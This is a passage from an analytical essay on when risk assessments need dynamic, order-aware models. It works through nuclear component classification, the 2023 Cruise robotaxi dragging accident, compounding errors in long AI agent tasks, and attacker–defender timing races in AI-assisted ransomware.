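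But the static results imply that such breaks happen only about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ times per year. At a plant with a total CDF of 10⁻⁵, making every large break end in core damage would raise the total to 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, so the value would be only 1.25. Unless the accumulators mattered enough in other accidents, they would already be below the threshold, and the dynamic result would not change that.

The simulated break was also in a hot leg, a pipe that carries water away from the core. Breaks in a cold leg, which brings water to the core, are usually more severe because some of the emergency water escapes before it can cool the fuel. An owner would have to simulate cold-leg breaks too before treating the accumulators as less important.

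The dynamic model was too coarse to classify most individual components. The static model contained more than 200 basic failures, of which 60 appeared in its minimal cut sets. Mandelli and colleagues combined these into fewer than 20 groups to limit the number of simulations. An owner would still need the static model to determine whether a particular valve qualified for relaxed requirements.

Their method also requires the analyst to decide which simulated failure times count as "failed". For a diesel generator, they suggest counting failures within about five minutes of starting. The diesel in the fictitious plant described earlier would fail that early in only about 1 run in 14,400, so 20,000 ordinary runs would probably contain one or two such failures. Importance sampling, which Mandelli and colleagues propose, would help.

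The US Department of Energy paid for the study, while plant owners would gain from cheaper equipment. An owner needs the NRC to approve its classification process before using the rule, and can then classify individual components itself. Mandelli and colleagues did not carry out that process or report that any plant had reclassified a component. Classification would be one of the easiest decisions considered here to test, because an owner that had already classified its equipment could correct a few success criteria with reactor-code runs, recalculate the importance measures and count how many components changed category.

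## The Cruise robotaxi accident of October 2023: does the order of events need a dynamic model?

In some of the nuclear cases, the same action helped or harmed depending on what came before it. For example, opening a relief valve early could be dangerous if injection was late. Something similar happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over out of traffic.

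The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and most of the public evidence comes from investigations that Cruise paid for. Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024). Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, advises readers to assume that both documents present the company as favorably as possible. Findings against Cruise therefore deserve more trust than findings in its favor.

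### Twelve seconds on 5th Street

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove toward a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A pedestrian entered the crosswalk against the signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. In the table, time zero is the moment the robotaxi hit her.

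| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is about 21.5 feet from where it will hit her | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
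| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath | Rising to at most 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins to stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet farther on | 0 |

Exponent calculates that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. It requested braking about half a second too late, after covering two thirds of the remaining distance. Exponent also concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her two seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision. Its view that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported. People typically take two to three seconds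 to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken another second or so.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose whether to stay put or pull over based on what the car had hit, which part of the car had hit it, and how severe the collision seemed. In this case, a frontal impact should have led to an emergency stop.

The software used the positions of its tracked objects just before the impact to work out where the impact had occurred. The pedestrian was lying too low and too close for the lidar, the car's laser sensors, to detect most of her. Only a raised leg was in view, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and directed the car to pull over.

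The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed where it was. However, its map mislabeled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected the place where it had stopped. Exponent identifies the misread impact as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. It also says an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

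Pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the side, because a car standing in traffic may cause another crash. California's rules use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car is supposed to reach when something goes wrong. But the Cruise car had a person underneath it, which made pulling over one of the worst things it could do. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which halted Cruise's commercial driverless service three weeks later, cites two grounds, the maneuver and Cruise's failure to tell the department about it.

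A static model could easily have missed the danger of dragging the pedestrian. Suppose an analyst had drawn an event tree with a branch for whether the car gets out of traffic after a collision, and had counted getting out as a success. The dragging would then have counted as a success, or as a partial one, since the car stopped early. The flaw would be in the success criterion, which ignored where the pedestrian was.

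### How much order can change an estimate

Suppose several components can each fail once during a day, independently and with equal probability, but cause harm only if they fail in one particular order. An ordinary fault tree counts every case in which they all fail. But n failures can occur in n! (n factorial) different orders, all equally likely, and only one of them causes harm. The tree therefore overstates the risk by a factor of 2 for two failures, 6 for three and 24 for four.

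*Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* shows how to calculate such sequences directly. For "A, then B, then C" within a period T, *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) leads to

P = ∫₀ᵀ f_C(t) [∫₀ᵗ f_B(τ) F_A(τ) dτ] dt,

where f is the probability density of a failure time and F is the probability that the failure has already happened. If the failures are rare and have constant hazard rates a, b and c, this comes to abcT³/6, compared with abcT³ for the three failures in any order. The factor of 6 therefore holds approximately even when the rates differ.

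Sometimes the time between failures matters instead. Suppose two components fail at random times in a 24-hour period and cause harm only if they fail within an hour of each other. The chance of that is 1 − (23/24)², or about 8.2 percent, so a fault tree that ignores the time between failures overstates the risk about twelvefold.

Ignoring a dependence can instead lead an analyst to underestimate the risk. Suppose failure A makes failure B ten times more likely from then on, while B has no effect on A. An analyst who assumes independence expects A to come first in half of the double failures. Those cases are ten times as likely as the analyst thinks, while the estimate for the other half is correct. The true risk of a double failure is therefore (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 times the estimate, as long as the probabilities are small. The same kind of error could arise for an AI agent doing a long task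 if an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

| What the static estimate ignores | Size of the error |
|---|---|
| Two failures do harm in only one order | 2 times too high |
| Three failures do harm in only one order | 6 times too high |
| Four failures do harm in only one order | 24 times too high |
| Two failures in 24 hours do harm only within an hour of each other | 12 times too high |
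| The first failure makes the second ten times likelier | 5.5 times too low |
| The same, but harm occurs only if that failure comes first | 5 times too low |

The last row combines two errors that partly cancel. If A only doubled the chance of B, the errors would cancel completely, and an analyst who made both would get the right answer by luck.

Analysts can make all of these corrections without a simulator by using dynamic fault trees, which add a few kinds of gate to ordinary fault trees. *One Net Fits All* (2018) defines a gate that fails only if its inputs fail in order from left to right, and another that makes one failure trigger others with a chosen probability. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) applies such trees to vehicles that must keep working after a fault, on the grounds that static trees cannot faithfully represent the vehicles'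 backups and dependencies.

The San Francisco accident can be described as four events: the Nissan's impact, the robotaxi's impact, the software's misreading of the collision and the pullover. The factor of 24 does not apply, because each event depended on those before it. For example, the software could not misread a collision that had not happened. There were therefore no harmless orders of the four events for a static model to count by mistake.

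Omitting a causal link can change the result much more than ignoring the order of unrelated failures. Suppose a robotaxi hits a pedestrian once in a million miles, and the car beside it does so once in 10 million miles (an invented figure). No competent analyst would treat the two impacts as independent, but if they were, the chance of both happening within the same three seconds, or about 80 feet of driving, would be around 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. If the other car's impact throws the person in front of the robotaxi one time in ten, the true figure is 10⁻⁸ per mile, nearly seven million times higher.

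### The accident as an event tree

An ordinary event tree can represent the dragging if it starts when the robotaxi hits a pedestrian and includes what the car does next. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal regulator's investigation, counts five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians. Cruise had reported over five million miles of driving by the time of the accident. The two figures may not cover the same period, but they suggest a frequency for the starting event of roughly one collision per million miles.

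The branch probabilities below are fictitious. The person ends up under the car in 20 percent of collisions. In half of those cases, the software locates the impact incorrectly, and in 30 percent of those, it also rejects the car's stopping place.

| Person under car | Software places impact | Software accepts stopping place | Car's next move | Dragging | Frequency per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
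| No | (does not matter) | (does not matter) | Stays or pulls over | No | 0.80 |
| Yes | Correctly | (does not matter) | Stays | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | Wrongly | Yes | Stays | No | 0.07 |
| Yes | Wrongly | No | Pulls over | Yes | 0.03 |

The last row is equivalent to one dragging about every 33 million miles. I chose the probabilities so that this result would fall within the range in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

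The tree has no time axis and doesn't need one. The map error existed before the car set out, so its place in the sequence doesn't matter.

The analyst does have to use the probability of a misreading given that someone is under the car. Suppose the software misplaces the impact in half the collisions that leave someone under the car, but in only 2 percent of the others. Using the average over all collisions, 11.6 percent, would give one dragging in about 144 million miles, which understates the frequency by a factor of 4.3. The lidar's blind area links the two branches, much as bad weather linked the repair time and the time available in the earlier diesel example.

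The tree also helps to compare remedies. Correcting the map would have prevented few draggings elsewhere, because a car that hits someone in an inner lane has a reason to pull over even if its map is correct. Cruise instead changed its collision-detection software and reported that the updated car would have stayed still in this accident.

Koopman favors a simpler safeguard, which is to make the car wait for remote staff before moving after such a collision. Staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car paused for only a twentieth of a second. A ten-second wait would have given them time to connect, though perhaps not to understand what had happened. Cruise at first classified the accident as minor, apparently because of how the remote staff described it. A safer rule would keep the car still until someone confirmed that nobody was underneath it.

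The main drawback of that rule is blocked traffic, for which Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism. With only five pedestrian collisions on record, the rule would rarely have applied, though it would also have stopped cars that hit debris, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. An owner could accept the blocked traffic without knowing whether draggings happen every 10 million miles or every 100 million.

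Cruise did face a decision that depended on how often such accidents happen. The day after the accident, its safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify grounding it, given the cars' overall record. Vogt called the accident an "edge case". Yet the cars had driven only five million miles, too few to show that draggings were very rare. If draggings happened once per 10 million miles on average, the chance of at least one in five million miles would be 39 percent; at once per 100 million, it would be 5 percent.

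Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October, the day it reached its recurrence estimate. It also cited California's suspension two days earlier, so the estimate may not have been the deciding reason. A twofold correction for the order of events would have made little difference to an estimate with a tenfold range.

### Would a simulation have found it?

The event tree is easy to draw now that the order of events is known. Supporters of simulation can fairly object that an analyst had to think of the last row before adding it, whereas a simulator might have produced it without anyone thinking of it beforehand.

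Simulating ordinary driving would have been an inefficient way to look. At Cruise's estimated frequencies, it would take 30 million to 300 million simulated miles to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such collision. Starting each run with a pedestrian collision would be far quicker. With the fictitious probabilities above, 3 percent of those runs end in dragging, so 100 runs give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dragging case.

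Those runs would work only if the simulated person stayed in the scene after the impact and could end up under the car. The simulator would also have to reproduce the lidar's blind area and run the real collision software. If the person vanished on impact, or if the simulator gave the software her exact position, all 100 runs could end with the car safely at the roadside. The engineers would have to include a person under the car as a possibility, though they would not have to foresee the whole sequence.

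After the accident, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing driving data and running extensive simulations of comparable circumstances. This suggests that its tools could represent at least part of the problem. It is weaker evidence that the tools would have found the problem before the accident, because by the time of the review the engineers knew what to look for.

A review on paper might also have found the hazard. The software sorted objects into two types and impacts into four locations, making eight combinations. Each could be mistaken for any of the other seven, so there were 56 possible errors to check. In one of them, the software places a person who is in front of the car at its side. An analyst who asked where that person would be when the car pulled over would have found the hazard. Engineers could also have fed false positions to the collision software, much as Brookhaven's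 researchers ran the feedwater controller's software with failed components.

The dragging therefore looks mainly like a failure of completeness, in which the safety analysis left out or dismissed a scenario that mattered. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked this pedestrian. Her path over the Nissan and into the next lane was unusual, but according to Cruise's recall report, the fault could occur after a collision with any pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Someone who had tripped in front of the robotaxi could have faced the same danger, even with no second car involved.

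Dynamics mattered more in the first impact. Whether the robotaxi hit the pedestrian depended on its speed, its distance from her, and a half-second delay in braking. Koopman notes that it had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. To estimate how often such a car would hit someone thrown into its path, an analyst would have to vary all these quantities together, which is easier in a simulator than in a tree. Simulation should also cost a robotaxi company less than a nuclear plant owner, since the company already tests its software in a driving simulator.

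## Long tasks by AI agents: does the chance of failure depend on what went before?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. A long task can take hundreds of steps. If every step carries the same risk, a static risk model needs only one number per agent. If an early mistake makes later ones more likely, the risk model has to keep track of some of what has happened, though this doesn't necessarily require a simulator.

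### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest answer. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, had collected 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. It rated each task by how long a person needs for it and measured how often various agents succeeded. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The probability of completing a task of length t is then

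S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, except that it counts the minutes a person would need and not the minutes the agent takes.

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Solving for t gives the task length for any other success rate. An agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 0.32h, and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about h/69. With an 8-hour horizon, the 80 percent length is about two and a half hours and the 99 percent length is about seven minutes.

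Ord proposes that a long task consists of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from a failed one. If this holds, the agent's history doesn't affect its chance of failure. An analyst could then put S(t) on a single branch of an event tree, and a dynamic model would add nothing.

The early evidence roughly fit a constant hazard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, from which a constant hazard predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. The measured value was 15. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that in March 2026 METR put the same model's horizons at about 55 and 20 minutes. The predicted 80 percent horizon is now 18 minutes, which is slightly too low, whereas the earlier prediction was slightly too high.

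A rival account, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like an opponent's rating in chess. In its simplest form, the agent succeeds with probability h/(h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80 percent horizon is then a quarter of h, which fits METR's first pair of figures almost exactly and the second pair less well. On this account, long tasks are just harder and nothing accumulates during them, so there may be no process in time for a dynamic model to describe.

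### Why the success curve cannot settle it

Ord withdrew the constant-hazard proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a second number, k, to let the hazard change:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. k was below 1 for every agent, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table compares the three curves for an agent with the same 50 percent horizon.

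| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a task of length 4h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.32h | h/69 | 6% |
| Difficulty rating | 0.25h | h/99 | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 0.15h | h/1,160 | 20% |

The last two curves happen to agree at four times the horizon and diverge again on longer tasks. They also differ twelvefold on the length of task an agent can do with 99 percent reliability. For an agent with an 8-hour horizon, one curve gives about five minutes and the other 25 seconds. Ord found a similar gap between the Weibull curve and METR's curve, which fits slightly better, and concluded that 99 percent horizons are deeply uncertain. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for a risk analyst than memory, because a safety case is usually about rare failures, and METR's measurements are most informative about the 50 percent point.

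The falling hazard may also be an illusion. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half, and the hazard stays constant during each task. The agent fails 29 percent of one-hour tasks. But an analyst who reads the overall success curve as a survival curve would conclude that only 9 percent of attempts that last seven hours fail in the eighth. The rate appears to fall because most of the tasks that remain by then are easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

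Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a general proof that a curve like METR's that seems to show a falling hazard could equally come from tasks with constant or even rising hazards. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because each task appears at only one length.

Repeated attempts at the same task do help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant within each task, two separate attempts both succeed exactly as often as a single attempt at a task twice as long. In the example above, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 55 percent of the time, as does a single attempt at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, two attempts both succeed as often as a single attempt at a task less than twice as long.

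Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data. For the most capable models, the typical factor was about 1.3 in the older release and 1.4 in the newer one, which suggests a rising hazard. The result was statistically clear for all five of these models in the older release and for nine of ten in the newer one. However, it disappeared in the newer release when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in either release.

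The best current reading of METR's data is that Ord's retraction was premature, though the original proposal may also be wrong. A rising hazard in Zhao's sense could mean that earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Distinguishing between these explanations would require attempts at the same task cut to several lengths, which METR's data do not include. The newest models Zhao names, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, date from late 2025.

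### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested directly whether a model's chance of failure depends on earlier steps. They gave language models a list of common words, each paired with a number. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the models could fail only in carrying out the plan.

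Nearly all the models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per step, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

The model might have become less accurate because the text grew longer, whatever it contained, or because it was imitating its own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by rewriting the record of past turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the total correctly, so a wrong total inherited from earlier turns did not count against it. Accuracy fell as they planted more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters,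 such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect after a history without errors but still got worse after one with errors. Because the researchers planted the errors, harder problems cannot explain the result.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Today's leading agents also reason this way, so the 2025 result is partly out of date. But later tests suggest that reasoning does not always remove the effect.

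In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. Performance typically fell by 10 to 20 percent. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52 percent correct to 18, while GPT-5 went from 89 to 88 and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99. On 13 problems from the following year, GPT-5 fell from 88 to 82. Telling the open-weight models that the solution was wrong did not eliminate the drop. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), performance dropped by 10 to 42 percent after one earlier mistake and by 24 to 62 percent after five.

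In both of these studies, the mistake concerned the question the model was about to answer, so it was easy to copy. An agent's mistake at step 20 may have less effect on an unrelated decision at step 60. Reliability over a long run also depends on the kind of work. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes long runs in which models became worse at recognizing records they had seen before, but kept a running count without error and handled each new record about as well as at the start. A single error rate per step would hide these differences.

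### Evidence from real agent runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence from realistic work. It covers 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models. Human annotators found the first mistake in each run, and the software engineering and computer use runs also have labels for every step.

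| Kind of task | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step | Task solved despite a first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% | 72% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 19% |

After a wrong step, the next one is 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong as it is after a correct step. Differences in task difficulty could produce this pattern even if no mistake caused another. If the agent made mistakes on 40.4 percent of steps in 12 percent of the software runs and none in the rest, with steps independent within each run, the error rate would still be 3.0 percent after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one. That split is unrealistic, because about half of the software runs in Rahman and colleagues' benchmark are failed runs with a marked mistake. But a milder mixture of easy and hard tasks could still explain part of the increase.

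Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, raise the same objection to most studies of this kind. They put more weight on Sinha and colleagues' experiments with planted errors and on an analysis that compared repeated runs of the same task by the same model. In that analysis, after an unusual tool call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. Overall, the evidence supports some real dependence, but nobody has measured its size for current agents at work.

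The difference in recovery, shown in the last column of the table, may matter more to a risk analyst. Rahman and colleagues attribute it to feedback. Software agents overlooked most of their own mistakes, but a failing test or an error message exposed them. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback to help them fix it.

### Two slips in a hundred steps

Whether memory changes a risk estimate depends on what counts as failure. If the first mistake ruins the task, later mistakes don't affect the success rate, so a constant chance of a first mistake would give Ord's curve exactly. Memory matters when harm takes more than one mistake, or when the agent can repair the first.

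Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, slips on 1 percent of them, and does harm if it slips twice. The first slip might be deleting a backup and the second overwriting the original. If slips are independent, the probability of harm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.26.

Now let the slip rate rise to 5 percent after the first slip. A Markov chain handles this with two states, "no slip yet" and "one slip", plus a final state for harm. If a and b are the probabilities of the first two states, each step updates them as follows:

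new a = 0.99a

new b = 0.95b + 0.01a

A spreadsheet with a hundred rows, starting from a = 1 and b = 0, gives a = 0.366 and b = 0.090 without a simulator. The remaining 0.54 is the probability of harm, about twice the estimate that assumes independence.

The size of the error depends on the length of the task. Over 20 steps the two estimates are 0.017 and 0.067, a factor of four apart. Over 500 steps they are much closer, at 0.96 and 0.99, because the agent will almost certainly slip twice in either case. As with the triggered failures in the robotaxi section, ignoring the dependence distorts the estimate most where harm is rare.

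An analyst with enough records of past runs might never notice that the chance of a slip depends on what went before. If 54 percent of the runs ended in harm, a static model that treats slips as independent would match that total exactly with a slip rate of 1.8 percent. The false assumption becomes a problem when the analyst uses the model to choose a remedy.

| Change to the agent | Probability of harm, Markov chain | Forecast of the fitted static model |
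|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Halve the rate of first slips | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Stop the first slip from raising the rate | 0.26 | No such input |
| Find and undo a first slip, with a 25% chance at each step | 0.15 | No such input |

The static model has one slip rate, so the only remedy it can assess is making the agent more careful throughout, and it overestimates how much that would help. It cannot assess the best remedy in the table, which is to catch the first slip. In the earlier case, the static total was about right but the ranking of sequences was wrong, whereas here the error is in the ranking of remedies, which a developer would use to decide what to pay for.

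A static tree would do better if it had one branch for whether the agent slips at all (63 percent) and another for whether it slips again (86 percent of those cases). If slips were independent, the second figure would be only 42 percent, so the tree would show that they are not. It would not show how much a repair at step 10 helps compared with one at step 60. The chain is a simpler way to find that than adding more branches.

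Wang and colleagues use a chain of the same form, with states for clean, contaminated and failed runs, and reach a similar conclusion. With their illustrative rates, raising the chance of recovery at each step from zero to 25 percent raises the chance that a run survives 100 steps from about 10 percent to about 60 percent.

Wang and colleagues' own data suggest that recovery is often poor. In 95 failed runs by teams of agents, the original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way in. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the end, but agents rarely acted on it, and no response fully removed the error. These figures cannot be used to estimate a recovery rate, because the study covered only failed runs and an AI model annotated them. They are more useful for choosing a repair. Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have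 been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, so an agent returned to that state would probably have repeated the mistake.

### Where the numbers would come from

Collecting data for such a chain should be much cheaper than simulating a reactor, because developers can run the agent itself as often as they like. The two METR releases that Zhao used contain more than 60,000 runs in total, though some runs appear in both.

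Labeling the steps is harder. Rahman and colleagues needed two annotators per run and a third to settle disagreements. The best of the six leading AI models they tried as judges found the first mistake in only 27 percent of the software runs and 32 percent of the computer-use runs. An analyst who relied on those judges would get the slip rates wrong, and using a more elaborate risk model would not correct them.

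A useful chain also has to track whether the damage from an earlier mistake is still there. A chain with only two states, "last step correct" and "last step wrong", fitted to Rahman and colleagues' software figures, would imply that a streak of mistakes lasts 1.7 steps on average, after which the agent is back to normal. But if the agent has deleted a file, a correct step afterwards does not bring it back. Lasting damage is harder to identify from a log than whether the last command was sensible.

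*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a way to automate part of this. The software groups similar steps into states, counts the transitions between them, and tests whether the current state is enough to predict the next one or whether the previous state also matters. If the test fails, a chain based only on the current state leaves out too much history. On data not used for fitting, the predicted chance of success by a given step was off by at most about 5 percentage points. All of that data came from controlled experiments, and the method has not yet been tested on the raw records of agents on standard software benchmarks.

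### Time in risk frameworks for AI

These chains estimate how reliable an agent is, but a PRA must also cover what harm could follow and by what route. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, sets out a general framework for this, with a workbook to guide assessors. It has three main parts. Assessors first search for hazards by sampling systematically from the aspects of an AI system that could cause harm. They then model risk pathways by tracing causal steps forward from a hazard and backward from a harm. Finally, they record their uncertainty and their reasons for each estimate.

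None of the three is specifically a method for timing. Time would fit most naturally into the pathways, since a chain of causes already shows what leads to what. In the two-slip example, an assessor could correctly write the order as "first slip, second slip, harm". But the estimate would still depend on how many steps the agent takes, how much the first slip raises the rate, and how quickly anyone undoes that slip, none of which the chain of causes supplies.

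This seems easy to fix without a new framework. The assessor could calculate the 0.54 in a spreadsheet and enter it as the probability of that pathway, much as the NRC's software corrects a static blackout estimate with a separate calculation of failure and repair times. The assessor would need to recalculate the figure whenever the developer gave the agent longer tasks or a better way to catch its mistakes. With agents that change every few months, forgetting to do so may be more likely to cause errors than the choice between a static and a dynamic model.

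## AI-assisted computer intrusion: a race between attacker and defender

A break-in to a computer network is also a long task made up of steps, and AI can help with many of them. But here a defender is trying to interrupt the task, so the outcome depends on how fast each side works. Quantitative models of the risk usually don't represent time.

### Multiplying through the stages

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models for SaferAI, an organization that works on managing the risks of AI. Each model covers one combination of attacker, victim and method, and multiplies four factors:

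annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success.

One model covers ransomware, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. Without AI, it gives about $102 million a year (10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million) for one class of skilled gang attacking small and medium-sized businesses.

The 0.064 is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, all of which must succeed for the attack to succeed. These include 0.60 for getting into the network, 0.50 for running malicious software there and 0.80 for the final step, disrupting the victim's files. Experts estimate each probability assuming the previous step succeeded, so the model allows for dependence between steps, but it doesn't represent how long each step takes.

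To include AI in the models, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve certain tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts did this for the ransomware model, and a language model simulated the experts for the other eight. Estimated risk was higher in seven of the nine models with the best AI of late 2025. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. That seems right, since the human experts' estimates of the increase in ransomware risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

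In their ransomware model, Murray and colleagues count avoiding detection within the other steps rather than as a separate step. They consider time only when justifying particular numbers. For the 0.50, they argue that an attacker who moves quickly may escape a security team too small to respond to every alert. They also estimate that an attempt takes about five person-days, which would limit a gang to about 150 attempts a year. Two other methods gave 350 and 400, and they settled on 200.

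A faster attacker would therefore change two inputs. The number of attempts would rise, which an analyst could easily see and update. The chance of escaping detection would also rise, but the model doesn't separate it from the success probabilities. Experts may have allowed for speed when they estimated the effect of AI, but the model doesn't show how much. The benchmarks score only whether an AI system solves a task, so they are little help.

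### Two rates

Suppose an intruder needs 10 hours on average to finish, while the defenders need 5 hours on average to notice and remove the intruder. If both times are exponential and independent, and both clocks start at the break-in, the probability that the attacker finishes first is

P = a / (a + d),

where a and d are the two sides' rates per hour. (The diesel example's comparison of time required with time available has the same form.) With a = 0.1 and d = 0.2, the attacker wins one race in three.

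If AI cuts the attacker's average time to 1 hour, the attacker wins 1/1.2, or 83 percent, of the time. An event tree with a fixed two-in-three chance of timely detection, estimated when attackers were slower, would still put the attacker's chance at 33 percent, which is too low by a factor of 2.5.

An attacker who works ten times faster has ten times the odds of winning. A network that used to lose 1 percent of these races would lose 9 percent, while one that used to lose 90 percent would lose 99 percent. The proportional increase is largest for the best-defended networks, where an analyst might have felt safest keeping the old figure.

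The fixed tree also has no input for response time, so analysts cannot use it to estimate how much a faster security team would help. With the formula, halving the defenders' average response time to 2.5 hours lowers the attacker's chance of success from 83 to 71 percent. Bringing that chance back to one in three would require an average response time of 30 minutes.

Timing changes the conclusion here, and an analyst can show this with a simple calculation from two rates, then enter the result in an ordinary event tree. Simulating a whole network in detail would improve the answer only if it also supplied better rates.

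An analyst adding the race to SaferAI's model could not simply multiply the existing 0.064 by a new detection factor, because that would count detection twice. The analyst would first have to separate software that blocks an attack instantly from people who respond to an alert. For example, the 0.50 might consist of a 0.75 chance of not being blocked and a two-in-three chance of finishing before people respond. A tenfold speed-up would raise the chance of finishing in time to 0.95 and the estimated harm from $102 million to about $146 million a year, before counting any extra attempts. That increase, a factor of 1.43, is much smaller than the factor of 2.5 because this attacker was already winning most of the races.

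### When two averages are not enough

The formula is exact only when the times are exponentially distributed. The table keeps the same averages (5 hours for the defenders, and 10 hours or 1 hour for the attacker) and changes the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Attacker wins at 10 hours | Attacker wins at 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| One exponential time for each side | 33% | 83% |
| Attacker must finish five equal stages | 19% | 82% |
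| Defenders must detect and then respond, 2.5 hours each | 36% | 92% |
| Defenders average 1 hour in nine cases out of ten, 41 hours in the tenth | 16% | 55% |
| Neither side's time ever varies | 0% | 100% |

The attacker's speed affects the chance of success in every row, but by widely varying amounts. With five stages, the slower attacker can be discovered at each one and rarely completes them all, so the speed-up more than quadruples the chance of success. A short Markov chain or an integral is enough to calculate any of these rows, but the analyst needs to know the shape of the distributions as well as their averages.

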